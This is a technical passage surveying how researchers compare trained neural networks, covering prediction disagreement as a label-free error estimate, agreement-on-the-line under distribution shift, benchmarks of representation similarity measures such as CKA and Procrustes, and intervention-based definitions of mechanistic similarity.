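Prediction mismatch looks much more useful in other studies of large groups of networks. Mania and colleagues found that ImageNet classifiers share far more errors than they would by chance, and that the same is true of CIFAR-10 models from large automated searches over training settings and network designs. If trained networks generally fail on the same inputs, the few inputs on which they disagree may carry information about their other errors.

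*Assessing Generalization via Disagreement* (Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2021) reports that the mismatch between two training runs is often close to the error rate of each, although the error rates alone would allow anything from zero to twice that. Nakkiran and Bansal had already reported this for networks that learn from separate training sets. Jiang and colleagues found it for networks trained on the same data, where they had expected much less mismatch. For several kinds of image classifier, the error rate was typically between 1 and 1.3 times the mismatch. This held as they varied the width, depth and other settings of the networks, so the mismatch also tracked small changes in error.

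Because mismatch requires no labels, a developer could train the same network twice, run both copies on new unlabelled images, and estimate the error rate from the share of conflicting predictions.

Jiang and colleagues explain the result through calibration. Imagine training the network a very large number of times, and let p_k be the share of runs that predict class k for a given input. Two randomly chosen runs agree on class k with probability p_k², so they disagree with probability

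1 − Σ p_k².

Suppose these shares are calibrated, so that among all inputs where a share p_k of the runs predicts class k, the correct answer is k for a proportion p_k of them. A random run then correctly predicts class k with probability p_k × p_k on such inputs, so its expected error rate is also 1 − Σ p_k². Mismatch and error are therefore equal on average over runs. Jiang and colleagues prove this under a slightly weaker condition, which requires calibration only for all classes taken together.

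For example, suppose 80% of runs label each photograph in a group "cow" and 20% label it "camel". Two runs then disagree on 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of the photographs on average. If 80% of the photographs show cows and 20% show camels, the average error is also 32%. If they all show camels, the average error is 80%, but the mismatch is still 32%.

The proof applies to any distribution, including shifted data, if the runs are calibrated on it. Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, argue that this condition is hard to rely on. They found that calibration can get worse as disagreement rises, which is when an estimate of the error matters most. Checking calibration on new data also requires labels, which the method was meant to avoid.

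Mismatch can differ from the error rate even on in-distribution data. The 100 BERT models had a mean mismatch of 6.9% on MNLI but an error rate of about 16%. The ResNet-50 copies had a mismatch of 16.0% on ImageNet but an error rate of 24.1%. In both cases, using mismatch to estimate error would have made the networks look considerably more accurate than they were.

Jiang and colleagues also tested the equality under distribution shift. They trained networks on one style of image (photographs, artworks, cartoons or sketches, all with the same seven classes) and tested them on the others. For networks pretrained on ImageNet, mismatch was close to the error rate for every pair of training and test styles except photographs to cartoons, photographs to sketches, and sketches to photographs.

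### Agreement before and after a shift

Earlier work had shown that for many distribution shifts, a network's accuracy on the new data is close to a linear function of its accuracy on the old data. In *Agreement-on-the-Line*, Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022) found that in those cases, the agreement between two networks on the new data is also a linear function of their agreement on the old data, with nearly the same slope and intercept. This relation doesn't require mismatch to equal the error rate.

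The linear relation holds between the values Φ⁻¹(a), where a is an accuracy or agreement and Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. This transformation stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, so a rise from 98% to 99% becomes a larger change than a rise from 50% to 51%.

The researchers compared hundreds of networks on more than 20 shifts. In the table, R² is the share of the variation the line explains.

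| Shift | Accuracy: slope | Accuracy: R² | Agreement: slope | Agreement: R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 with added fog | 0.83 | 0.995 | 0.87 | 0.996 |
| New photographs for the ImageNet classes | 0.95 | 0.997 | 0.97 | 0.993 |
| Satellite images (fMoW) | 0.95 | 0.998 | 0.95 | 0.995 |
| Camera traps (iWildCam) | 0.70 | 0.738 | 0.41 | 0.424 |
| Cancer tissue (Camelyon17) | 0.37 | 0.263 | 0.38 | 0.226 |

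To use the relation, a developer measures the agreement between many pairs of networks on each dataset and fits a line, without using any labels. The line converts a network's known accuracy on the old data into an estimate for the new data. With fog on CIFAR-10, the agreement line has a slope of 0.870 and an intercept of −0.239. For a network with 95% accuracy on clean images, Φ⁻¹(0.95) is 1.645, so the estimate is Φ(0.870 × 1.645 − 0.239), or about 88.3%. Baek and colleagues also fitted a line to the accuracies themselves, which requires labels, and that line gives 87.4%.

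On shifts with a strong linear relation, the average error of such estimates was at most 2%. The agreement line was weak on the same shifts as the accuracy line, so a poor fit for agreement suggests a poor fit for accuracy too. The relation held between networks with different architectures, and even between snapshots from a single training run. It didn't hold in the same way for older methods such as random forests, whose agreement and accuracy lines could have different slopes.

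The relation still has no general proof. *Demystifying Disagreement-on-the-Line in High Dimensions* (Lee, Moniri and colleagues, 2023) analyses a simpler setting, random-feature regression, which uses two-layer networks whose first layer stays at its random initial weights while training adjusts the second. Each network outputs a number rather than a class, so disagreement is the mean squared difference between two networks' outputs. The inputs follow a normal distribution, and the shift changes how much they vary in each direction.

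Lee and colleagues distinguish pairs of networks that share their training data, pairs that share their random first-layer weights, and pairs that share neither. Whether disagreement follows an exact line depends on which of these the two networks share and on how many parameters they have relative to the amount of data. When the line is exact, it has the same slope as the line for error, but its intercept can differ. If it does, an estimate that assumes equal intercepts will be systematically off. With ridge regularization, which penalises large weights during training, the linear relation is only approximate. Their experiments on real images, including corrupted CIFAR-10 images, largely matched the theory.

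Comparing full probabilities can improve the estimates when the relation is strong, as Schirmer and colleagues found with the Jensen–Shannon divergence. They also tested the Hellinger distance between two networks' probabilities p and q,

H = √(½ Σ (√p_c − √q_c)²),

which ranges from 0 to 1. It gave the best error estimates on 17 of the 22 image degradations with a strong linear relation. For light fog on CIFAR-10, the average percentage error fell from 2.26% with predicted classes to 0.70%. Like the Jensen–Shannon divergence, the Hellinger distance did worse than predicted classes over all degradations of CIFAR-10, with a median percentage error of 10.15% compared with 8.05%. The linear relation also became weaker as the networks' calibration got worse, whichever score the researchers used.

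### Predicting which inputs cause disagreement

A disagreement rate doesn't show which inputs the networks disagree on. In *Predicting Multi-View Rashomon Representation* (September 2026), Ma, Han and colleagues asked whether one network's representation of an image is enough to predict how differently other networks represent it.

Ma and colleagues measured disagreement between networks' hidden representations rather than their predicted classes. For each image, they found the 50 ImageNet training images with the most similar representations in each network. The agreement between two networks is the share of these neighbours they have in common. The researchers computed this score for three pretrained image networks (CLIP, DINOv2 and a vision transformer) and trained a small additional network to predict it from only one network's representation of the image.

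On new ImageNet images, the correlation between predicted and measured agreement was between 0.71 and 0.75, depending on which network supplied the representation. Disagreement between these networks is therefore far from random. The predictor also worked when the representation came from a network outside the pair being compared, though the correlation fell to 0.58.

| Severity of added noise | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
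|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between predicted and measured agreement | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.39 |

The predictor remained usable under moderate noise but became much less reliable under the heaviest noise. Ma and colleagues suggest that such images differ too much from what it had learned from ImageNet. On other datasets without added noise, the correlation ranged from 0.41 for satellite images to 0.66 for aircraft. A warning system built this way would be least reliable on some of the data where it is most needed.

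Predicted disagreement was also only weakly related to classification errors. Its rank correlation with a measure of how wrong a CLIP-based classifier was on each image averaged 0.21 across nine datasets.

### Why these findings are compatible

Baek and colleagues found that accuracy on familiar data predicts accuracy on corrupted images almost perfectly, while D'Amour and colleagues found almost no relation between the two. Much of the difference comes from the range of networks they studied. Suppose each network's accuracy on corrupted images equals its accuracy on familiar data minus a constant, plus a deviation that varies between networks with a standard deviation of one percentage point. If a mixed group of networks has accuracies on familiar data with a standard deviation of 10 points, a linear fit explains 99% of the variation in accuracy on corrupted images. If a group of reruns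 has a standard deviation of only 0.1 points on familiar data, the fit explains 1%.

The individual deviations are the same size in both groups. They are small compared with the differences between good and bad networks in the mixed group, but they make up nearly all the differences among reruns of one network. These deviations are what matter for judging whether two equally accurate networks will behave alike.

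Whether the linear relation holds also depends on the kind of shift. In *Agreement-on-the-Line*, it held for newly collected versions of familiar datasets, for fog and snow, and for satellite images. It was weak for tissue images and camera traps, where networks with similar accuracy on the old data could have very different accuracy on the new data. The paper mentions studies that found a negative correlation but does not examine them.

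No method that uses only predictions can estimate error under every distribution shift. Lee and colleagues note that disagreement between classifiers does not depend on labels. If two datasets contain the same inputs with different correct answers, the classifiers therefore disagree equally often on both, even though their error rates differ.

Results on HANS show that mismatch can be much lower than error when a shortcut stops working. On the examples where lexical overlap gives the wrong answer, the 100 BERT models had a mean error rate of 72%. With two labels, if a share p of the models is right about an example, two of them disagree with a probability of about 2p(1 − p), so a mean accuracy of 28% limits the average mismatch to about 41%. On passive sentences, no model was right more than 4% of the time, so any two models disagree on at most 8% of the examples, while each is wrong on at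 least 96%. Judged by mismatch alone, the models would have seemed good at passives, although they had nearly all failed in the same way.

The example with shapes and backgrounds shows what determines the size of this gap. Suppose we train a network many times, and a share q of the runs relies on background, like G, while the others rely on shape, like F. Runs of the same kind always agree. Two randomly chosen runs are of different kinds with probability 2q(1 − q), and they then disagree on every image where shape and background conflict. The table gives the average error and average mismatch on the training data (1% of images conflict), balanced data (50% conflict) and reversed data (all images conflict).

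| Share relying on background (q) | Training data: error / mismatch | Balanced data: error / mismatch | Reversed data: error / mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1% / 0.18% | 5% / 9% | 10% / 18% |
| 50% | 0.5% / 0.5% | 25% / 25% | 50% / 50% |
| 90% | 0.9% / 0.18% | 45% / 9% | 90% / 18% |
| 100% | 1% / 0% | 50% / 0% | 100% / 0% |

If half of the networks rely on background, mismatch equals error on all three datasets, even the reversed one. If 90% do, mismatch is far lower than error. Mismatch therefore stops matching error when most of the networks have learned the same shortcut, and not simply because a shift reverses that shortcut.

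In this simplified example, the ratio of mismatch to error is the same on every dataset, so labelled training data would be enough to reveal the problem. Real networks also make errors unrelated to the shortcut, and these can hide the problem. Suppose every run is also wrong on another 5% of images, and these errors add 5 percentage points to the mismatch. With q at 90%, error on the training data is then 5.9% and mismatch is about 5.2%, so the two seem to match well. On balanced data, error is about 50% and mismatch is about 14%.

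D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from what they call structural failure, in which a shortcut is so useful in the training data that the most accurate possible network has to use it. They cite a skin lesion classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around lesions they considered cancerous. The marks may reflect information that isn't otherwise in the image, so we should expect every accurate network trained on such images to use them. Those networks would agree with each other and all fail on unmarked lesions. With underspecification, the data permit several equally accurate solutions, so training runs can differ in which shortcuts they use, and comparing the resulting networks on shifted data can expose the difference.

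The average mismatch can estimate the average error perfectly even if no individual pair of networks has that mismatch. When q is 50%, the average mismatch on balanced data is 25%, but each pair disagrees on either none of the images or half of them. If a pair never disagrees, both networks may always be right, or both may be wrong half the time.

D'Amour and colleagues also proved that two networks can differ outside the training distribution even without an obvious shortcut. They studied large random-feature networks that differ only in their random first-layer weights. Any two have nearly the same error on the training distribution. Yet for each network there is a small shift of the inputs that roughly triples its error and hardly affects the error of an independently drawn network. The direction of the shift depends on that network's random weights, so averaging over many networks does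 not reveal it.

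## Tests of representation scores against known differences

The 100 BERT models that McCoy and colleagues trained agreed on most familiar examples but differed widely on the HANS examples where word overlap is misleading. A score computed from the hidden layers might have indicated this difference better than the models' predictions on familiar examples did. But different scores often give conflicting results, so researchers need pairs of networks whose similarity they already know to choose between them.

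Ding and colleagues borrow their logic from statistical testing. A good test for a disease is positive when the disease is present (sensitivity) and negative when it is absent (specificity). Likewise, a similarity measure should respond to differences that affect what a network does, but not to those that don't.

The known answer can come from how the researchers made the networks or from how the networks behave. Both require assumptions, especially about whether two training runs that differ only in their seed should count as the same.

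### Finding the same layer in a retrained network

Kornblith and colleagues trained ten image networks of the same design on CIFAR-10, each starting from different random weights. For each layer of one network, they looked for the most similar layer in another. They assumed that a good similarity measure would pick the layer at the same depth. The networks had ten layers, so guessing would be right about one time in ten.

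| Measure | How often it found the matching layer |
|---|---|
| CCA, mean correlation | 1.4% |
| CCA, mean squared correlation | 10.6% |
| SVCCA, mean correlation | 9.9% |
| SVCCA, mean squared correlation | 15.1% |
| PWCCA | 11.1% |
| Linear regression | 45.4% |
| CKA, linear | 99.3% |
| CKA, RBF kernel (three settings) | 80.6%, 99.1% and 99.3% |

Changing the share of variance that SVCCA keeps did not help. CKA's denominator was essential, since the numerator alone identified the matching layer only 22.2% of the time.

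Layer width probably explains part of CCA's failure. Wide layers get higher CCA scores by chance, so a very wide layer in the second network can look like the best match for many layers in the first. Kornblith and colleagues also ran the test on Transformers, where all the layers they compared had the same width. Every measure passed, and the mean squared CCA correlation was among the best. So the poor results in the table don't show that CCA is useless in general.

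In another experiment, the researchers compared CKA scores with each layer's classification accuracy. They built deeper versions of an image network by repeating its layers two, four or eight times. Doubling the depth improved accuracy, but the larger multiples reduced it. In the deepest network, CKA rated more than half of the layers as very similar to the last one. When the researchers trained a linear classifier on each layer, accuracy stopped improving less than halfway through the network, so CKA had correctly identified layers that added almost nothing to the task.

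Layer matching is a weak test of whether two networks share a mechanism. Suppose the shape network F and the background network G each had ten layers. A measure would pass by matching the fifth layer of F to the fifth layer of G, even though the two networks rely on different attributes. The test also favors measures that are insensitive to differences between seeds, and the HANS results show that these differences can include how much a model relies on word order.

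### Seeds, depth and deleted components

Ding and colleagues began with a similar test of specificity. For each of five pairs of BERT models pretrained from different seeds, they compared every layer of the first model with every layer of both models, then averaged the results over the pairs.

PWCCA did badly. It measured a greater distance between the seventh layers of the two models than between layer 7 and any other layer of the same model. By this measure, changing the seed matters more than moving from one end of the network to the other. CKA did much better, placing the two seventh layers closer to each other than layer 7 was to layer 4 or layer 10 of its own model. Procrustes distance was in between, since it distinguished layers only when they were four or five layers apart.

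When they tested sensitivity by deleting principal components, as described earlier, the ranking was the opposite. PWCCA detected the loss first and CKA detected it last.

Ding and colleagues suggest one explanation for both results. Random initialization adds noise, particularly in a layer's unimportant components, while successive layers of one network tend to preserve those components. CCA may give unimportant components too much weight, so it rates layers within a network as similar and networks trained from different seeds as dissimilar. CKA gives these components little weight, so it ignores the noise but also misses the loss of smaller components that the probe depends on.

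Both tests rely on intuitions about which representations should be similar, and the researchers say these intuitions need refining. They therefore designed further tests that use measured behaviour as the known answer.

### Comparing distances with behaviour

The procedure has four steps:

1. Collect a set of representations that differ in some respect, such as seed or layer.
2. Measure a behaviour for each one, such as accuracy on a certain task, and take the most accurate as the reference.
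3. For every other representation, record its distance from the reference and the difference in accuracy.
4. Compute the rank correlation between the distances and the accuracy differences.

The rank correlation is 1 if representations further from the reference always have larger accuracy differences, and 0 if distance and accuracy difference are unrelated. Ding and colleagues don't expect values near 1, because a measure should respond to every important difference between networks and each test covers only one of them.

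The reference is the most accurate representation because an inaccurate one may be far from the good representations and even further from other inaccurate ones that make different mistakes. Distances from it would then have little to do with accuracy.

The benchmarks contain 30,480 examples in total. In the table, "probe" means that the behaviour is the accuracy of a linear probe trained on the layer. In the other rows, the behaviour is the accuracy of the whole network on shifted data.

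| What varies | Behaviour | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT: pretraining seed and layer | Probe: does a sentence answer a question? | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| BERT: pretraining seed and layer | Probe: sentiment | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| BERT: pretraining seed and deleted components | Probe: sentiment | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| BERT: fine-tuning seed | HANS, misleading word overlap | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
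| Smaller BERT: pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Antonyms | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| Smaller BERT: pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Numerical reasoning | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| Image network: seed and layer | Probe: CIFAR-100 | 0.49 | 0.51 | – |
| Image network: seed and layer | Probe: house numbers | 0.36 | 0.37 | – |
| Image network: seed | Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 0.06 | 0.06 | – |

PWCCA has no results for the image networks because their layers had more neurons than there were inputs.

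All three measures do well when the networks differ in depth or in the number of deleted components, both of which greatly change probe accuracy. Procrustes is never far behind the best measure on the language tests, while CKA and PWCCA each have a clear weakness. But its average score on those tests is only slightly higher (0.58, compared with 0.56 for CKA and 0.54 for PWCCA).

### Familiar data and behaviour on HANS

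The HANS result bears most directly on whether similarity scores can predict behaviour after a distribution shift. Ding and colleagues compared the 100 fine-tuned models from McCoy and colleagues using representations computed only on ordinary MNLI examples, and the distances still contained information about behaviour on HANS. The result is also evidence against treating all variation between seeds as noise, because PWCCA, which is highly sensitive to the seed, did best.

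The strength of the relation depended on the layer. The table includes the plain mean of the canonical correlations, from the paper's appendix.

| Layer | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA | Plain CCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| 7 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| 9 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| 12 | 0.47 | 0.19 | 0.57 | 0.61 |

In the middle layers, the measures are about equally good. Towards the end of the network, CKA loses most of its predictive value, while plain CCA keeps nearly all of it. Plain CCA averages 0.58 over all twelve layers, slightly higher than PWCCA. The late-layer gap between CKA and CCA would make sense if those layers held the relevant differences in low-variance directions, which CKA hardly counts. Training is unlikely to devote much of the last layer to a distinction that rarely affects the answer on the training data. The experiment does not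 test this explanation.

The researchers resampled the 100 models 2,000 times to check whether the differences between measures could be due to chance. In layers 8 to 12, PWCCA was significantly better than Procrustes, and Procrustes was significantly better than CKA. In earlier layers, the differences were only sometimes significant.

A rank correlation of 0.57 means that the distances account for about a third of the variation in the ranking, which is useful but far too little for judging a single pair of models. The test also used the model with the highest accuracy on HANS as its reference. Finding that model requires labelled examples from the shifted data, which a developer would lack. With only familiar data, the developer could measure how far apart two models are, but would not know which of them handles word order better.

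The difference in accuracy is also an imperfect measure of how differently two models behave. The best model was right on 55% of these examples. If another model is right on 5%, the two must disagree on between 50% and 60% of them. But if the other model is also right on 55%, the accuracy difference is zero and the mismatch can be anything from 0% to 90%. When that mismatch is large, a measure that correctly puts the two models far apart would get a lower score for doing so.

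### Where all three measures fail

The correlations were much lower on the remaining tests with shifted data. For the antonym and numerical tests, Ding and colleagues pretrained a smaller version of BERT from ten seeds and fine-tuned each copy with ten more seeds. The average correlation with accuracy on the antonym test was at most 0.24. The correlation with accuracy on the numerical test was not statistically significant in most layers.

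The image test used 100 copies of a small network, ResNet-14, with a mean accuracy of 90.2% on CIFAR-10 and a standard deviation of 0.2 points. Across 19 kinds of image corruption, the average correlation between a network's distance from the reference network and its difference from it in accuracy was about 0.06. For Procrustes, the correlation ranged from 0.17 for one type of noise to −0.23 for altered contrast, where networks further from the reference tended to be closer to it in accuracy.

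Ding and colleagues offer two possible reasons. The accuracies varied less than on HANS, where they ranged from 0% to nearly 60%, so there was less signal to detect. It may also be harder to account for differences in pretraining and fine-tuning at the same time. The HANS models all began from the same pretrained weights, so their representations probably still had much in common, which would make the effect of fine-tuning easier to see. Models with separate pretraining can differ in many ways unrelated to antonyms or numbers, and a single distance combines all of these differences.

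If the second reason is right, the better result on HANS may not carry over to networks trained separately. This is uncertain because the HANS test differs from the others in task, model size and spread of accuracies, as well as in pretraining.

Ding and colleagues prefer to base measures of dissimilarity on the representations themselves and test these measures on models that differ in known ways. They argue against defining dissimilarity directly as a difference in behaviour, for instance on a handful of probing tasks, because a small set of probes may miss differences. In their experiments, representations with similar probe accuracy on familiar data often belonged to models with very different accuracy on shifted data. They suggest, among other things, testing the measures on models with backdoors, which are hidden rules that make a model misclassify certain inputs.

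### A benchmark with planted shortcuts

*ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2025) is a much larger comparison that puts 24 similarity measures through six tests. Two tests use the networks' predictions as the known answer, and the other four use differences that the researchers created.

| Test | What a good measure should do |
|---|---|
| Accuracy difference | Give lower similarity to networks whose accuracies differ more |
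| Output difference | Give lower similarity to networks whose individual predictions differ more |
| Label randomization | Separate networks trained with different shares of random labels |
| Shortcut affinity | Separate networks trained to rely on a shortcut to different degrees |
| Augmentation | Separate networks trained on data with different amounts of added noise or other changes |
| Layer monotonicity | Give lower similarity to layers of one network that are further apart |

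The benchmark covers seven datasets and 14 network designs. Seven designs classify images from CIFAR-100 or from 100 of ImageNet's classes. Three are language models (BERT, ALBERT and SmolLM2), which judge the sentiment of sentences or perform the MNLI task. The other four are graph networks, which classify linked items, such as scientific papers connected by citations, using each item's own features and those of its neighbours. The researchers compared the last hidden layer in every test except the layer test.

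The shortcut test comes closest to the example with shapes and backgrounds. In the image version, Klabunde and colleagues assigned each class a colour and placed a small coloured dot at a random position in every picture. In the training data, the dot's colour always matched the class for one group of networks, matched it in 75% of the pictures for a second group, and was unrelated to the class for a third. Instead of a dot, the language version used an extra token at the start of the text, and the graph version used extra input features that identified the class. Each group had five networks with different seeds.

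The researchers then tested all the networks on data with random shortcuts. Accuracy was generally lower for networks trained with a more reliable shortcut, which confirms that most of the networks had come to depend on it. The researchers left out groups whose accuracies were too close to another group's.

A measure passes if it rates two networks from the same group as more similar than two networks from different groups. To score each measure, the researchers ranked all pairs of networks from most to least similar. The score in the table below is the area under the precision–recall curve. It is roughly the share of pairs so far that are same-group pairs, calculated at each same-group pair in the list and then averaged. The score is 1 if all the same-group pairs come first. Three groups of five networks form 105 pairs, 30 of them within a group, so a random order would score about 0.29.

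The table gives results for one network and one dataset of each kind: ResNet18 on ImageNet, BERT on a sentiment dataset, and GraphSAGE (a graph network) on a graph of linked Flickr photographs.

| Measure | Images | Text | Graphs |
|---|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | 0.99 | 0.32 | 0.43 |
| SVCCA | 0.55 | 0.36 | 0.93 |
| Procrustes | 1.00 | 0.43 | 1.00 |
| CKA | 1.00 | 0.38 | 1.00 |
| Jaccard similarity of neighbours | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.83 |
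| Second-order cosine similarity | 1.00 | 0.64 | 1.00 |
| Difference in length of the mean activation vector | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.78 |

The two neighbour-based measures use only each input's nearest neighbours. For each input, Jaccard similarity lists the ten nearest neighbours in each representation and divides the number of inputs in both lists by the number in either list. Second-order cosine similarity also compares how close the input is to those neighbours.

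Many measures separated the groups perfectly or almost perfectly on images, but none of the 24 scored above 0.64 on text. Of the two CCA variants, PWCCA was nearly perfect on images and poor on graphs, while SVCCA showed the opposite pattern. A measure that works on images may therefore fail to detect a shortcut elsewhere.

The difficulty with text may come from pretraining. BERT models with different fine-tuning seeds tend to resemble each other, so Klabunde and colleagues started each one from a different pretrained copy to make the test harder. Two models in the same group therefore also differed in their pretraining, and this variation may have hidden the effect of the shortcut. Ding and colleagues suspected the same problem in their antonym and numerical tests.

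Results also varied between graph networks on the same data. On Flickr, CKA scored 1.00 for GraphSAGE but 0.28 for GCN and 0.33 for GAT, about what a random order would score. On a network of computer science papers, it scored at least 0.98 for all three. Klabunde and colleagues note that GraphSAGE was especially sensitive to shortcuts and the other designs were more robust, so part of the variation may reflect how much the groups differed rather than how good the measure was. However, second-order cosine similarity scored 1.00 for GCN on Flickr, so the GCN groups did differ there in a way that CKA did not detect.

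The perfect scores should also be read with some caution because Klabunde and colleagues computed the representations on data with random shortcuts, in which the dot's colour had nothing to do with the class. CCA could tell F and G apart on the balanced images, which these data resemble, but not on the training images. So the image results show that a measure can detect reliance on a shortcut when the data have been changed to make the shortcut independent of the label, but not that it would work on the original training distribution. Changing the data in this way requires knowing what the shortcut is.

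The researchers also note that they can't fully control what a network learns, and that two networks with identical behaviour could still process the input differently. They chose to look only at the last hidden layer because the predictions come directly from it, so the predictions can be used to check that the shortcut mattered there.

### Does the ranking of measures hold?

No measure did best on all three kinds of data. Over all six tests, CKA ranked first for text, eighth for images and eleventh for graphs. Jaccard similarity, which few researchers use, ranked first for images, and second-order cosine similarity ranked first for graphs. Procrustes ranked in the top half for all three, which fits its steady performance in the tests by Ding and colleagues.

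The layer test helps explain why studies disagree about PWCCA. Within single BERT and GraphSAGE networks, PWCCA ranked pairs of layers perfectly by their distance, with a rank correlation of 1.00, but the correlation was 0.11 for ResNet18. Although PWCCA tracked depth well within one BERT model, Ding and colleagues found that it scored matching layers of two BERT models as very different.

Small choices in preparing the data also matter. The benchmark includes two versions of the Procrustes distance that differ only in whether each representation is first scaled to the same overall size. When Klabunde and colleagues used them to distinguish BERT models trained on correct labels from those trained on random ones, the version with scaling scored 0.49 and the version without scored 0.86. The overall size of the activations apparently indicated whether a model had memorised its labels, and scaling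 removed that information.

The output test shows how well hidden-layer scores track prediction mismatch. Klabunde and colleagues used ten networks per dataset that differed only in their seed, and compared differences in the last hidden layer with the share of conflicting predictions. These are the rank correlations for CKA in the language models:

| Task | BERT | ALBERT | SmolLM2 |
|---|---|---|---|
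| MNLI | −0.01 | 0.57 | 0.12 |
| Sentiment | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.50 |

For graph networks, they ranged from −0.21 to 0.53. So even on familiar data, two networks with a lower CKA score don't reliably disagree more often. The networks compared have the same design and do the same task about equally well, so their CKA scores and disagreement rates vary little. But people often compare networks to choose between retrained copies of one network, and the CKA score can be uninformative for that purpose.

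Klabunde and colleagues recommend choosing a measure to suit the task. For general use, they suggest CKA or distance correlation, a related measure, for text, Jaccard similarity for images, and neighbour-based measures for graphs. These suggestions are based on results averaged over all six tests, so someone who mainly cares about shortcuts could reasonably choose differently. For example, CKA ranks first for text overall but scored only 0.38 on the BERT sentiment models in the shortcut test.

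### Removing the similarity of the inputs

*Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (Cui, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes an improvement to address the weakness of CKA mentioned earlier, that unrelated networks can score highly because they receive the same inputs. To show how large this effect can be, Cui, Kumar and colleagues made two random networks by adding strong noise to the weights of a trained one. The CKA between their first layers was 0.99, higher than the 0.95 between a pretrained image network and a fine-tuned copy of it.

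Their remedy changes the tables of similarities that CKA compares. Let K be the table for a layer and K₀ the table computed directly from the inputs, for example from their pixels. The corrected table is

K′ = K − αK₀, with α = Σ K₀ᵢⱼKᵢⱼ / Σ K₀ᵢⱼ²,

so α is the slope of an ordinary regression of one table's entries on the other's. The result may have negative eigenvalues, which no real set of activations could produce, so the method removes these before computing CKA as usual. The corrected score still ignores rotations and uniform scaling. On the networks above, it was 0.43 for the random pair and 0.72 for the pretrained and fine-tuned pair, which is the order one would expect.

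The correction can distinguish F from G in the simplest version of the shape and background example, where each input consists only of s and b, at equal strength. On the training data, α is ½ for both networks. The entries of F's corrected table are ½(sᵢsⱼ − bᵢbⱼ), and G's entries are the same numbers with the opposite sign. Removing the negative eigenvalues gives a corrected CKA of 0, whereas the ordinary CKA is 0.96.

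Real images vary in many more ways. If the input also has ten other attributes of the same strength that are unrelated to shape and background, α falls to 0.14 and the corrected score rises to 0.93. Shape and background then account for only a small part of the similarity between inputs, so the correction subtracts little of what they have in common. In more realistic cases, the correction may therefore do little to separate networks that use different but correlated attributes.

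Cui and colleagues first tested whether the corrected version of CKA could distinguish meaningful similarity from the similarity of random networks. They compared an ImageNet network with 50 networks trained on CIFAR-10, expecting the early layers to resemble each other because both kinds of network need similar low-level features. Averaged over the eight blocks of layers, ordinary CKA identified 24% of these pairs as clearly more similar than random ones, and the corrected version identified 50%. In the third and fourth blocks, ordinary CKA identified none of the pairs and the corrected version identified all of them. Neither version identified any pairs in the later blocks, where the researchers expect the two kinds of network to differ because their classes are different.

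The correction helped most when comparing scores across different kinds of data. The researchers fine-tuned a multilingual language model separately on English, Spanish, Polish and Russian sentences. English made up the largest part of the pretraining data, so they expected fine-tuning to change the model more for languages that were less similar to English. They measured the similarity between two languages by the error of a classifier trained to tell them apart. The rank correlation between this similarity and the CKA between the pretrained and fine-tuned models was −0.23 before the correction, the opposite sign from what they expected, and 0.72 after it. For images in four styles, such as photographs and sketches, the correlation rose from 0.68 to 0.75.

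Cui and colleagues repeated Ding and colleagues' test on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, using 50 copies of ResNet-18. Correcting for the similarity of inputs raised CKA's average rank correlation with accuracy only from 0.139 to 0.145, which suggests that input similarity was not the main reason for CKA's failure on this test. The improvement was largest for altered contrast, at about 15%, and smallest for one type of blur, at about 1%. Even then, the corrected distances accounted for only about 2% of the variation in the accuracy ranking.

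## Comparing networks by changing their inputs

The shortcut test in the *ReSi* benchmark alters the test images so that the shortcut no longer predicts the label. Lubana and colleagues use alterations of this kind to define similarity, calling two networks similar if both tolerate the same changes to the input.

### Mechanistic similarity

The definition has four steps:

1. Every image comes from a list of attributes, such as shape and background, that vary independently. A generating process turns each list into an image and a label, and no two lists give the same image.
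2. An intervention sets one attribute to a chosen value and regenerates the image. The other attributes and the original label stay as they were.
3. A network is invariant to an attribute if its loss, averaged over all the values that attribute can take, is the same as its loss on the original images.
4. Two networks are mechanistically similar if they are invariant to exactly the same attributes.

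We can apply this to F, which predicts from shape, and G, which predicts from background, using the error rate as the loss. When we change the shape, we keep the old label to test whether the prediction changes with the shape.

| Images | F's error | G's error |
|---|---|---|
| Training images | 0% | 1% |
| Background set at random | 0% | 50% |
| Shape set at random, label kept | 50% | 1% |

F is invariant to background but not to shape, and the reverse is true of G, even though the two networks agree on 99% of the training images and their hidden layers have a canonical correlation of 0.98.

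The definition also works in the cases where the representational measures failed. If two networks have identical hidden layers that store both shape and background, but their outputs use different attributes, the networks have opposite sets. The variant of F that stores the background without using it has the same set as F.

Lubana and colleagues write that their definition of similarity has the same motivation as prediction mismatch, but it counts the interventions that both networks are robust to instead of the examples on which their predictions differ. They argue that this suits distribution shift better, because robustness to a shift depends on how the data are generated.

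The argument is strongest when a network's loss is zero. Loss is never negative, so if its average over all backgrounds is zero, it is zero for each background. The network will then keep its accuracy no matter how common each background becomes, as long as nothing else changes. This holds even for backgrounds that never occurred with a given shape in training, where the bound on mismatch under shift is infinite. If the average loss is small but not zero, and the attribute has k equally likely values, the loss for any single value is at most k times the average.

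### Problems with the definition

The result depends on which attributes we choose. Suppose we describe the cow and camel pictures by shape s and by a "conflict" attribute c, which is −1 in 1% of images, and set the background to b = s·c. The attributes s and c are independent, as the definition requires, while shape and background are not. Intervening on s now changes both the shape and the background, so G's error rises to 50%. G is then not invariant to either attribute, even though the network and the pictures are the same as before.

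Nobody has a complete list of the attributes in photographs, and it is hard to replace a background without changing anything else. Lubana and colleagues tested only synthetic attributes and suggest that later work could use generative models to alter natural images.

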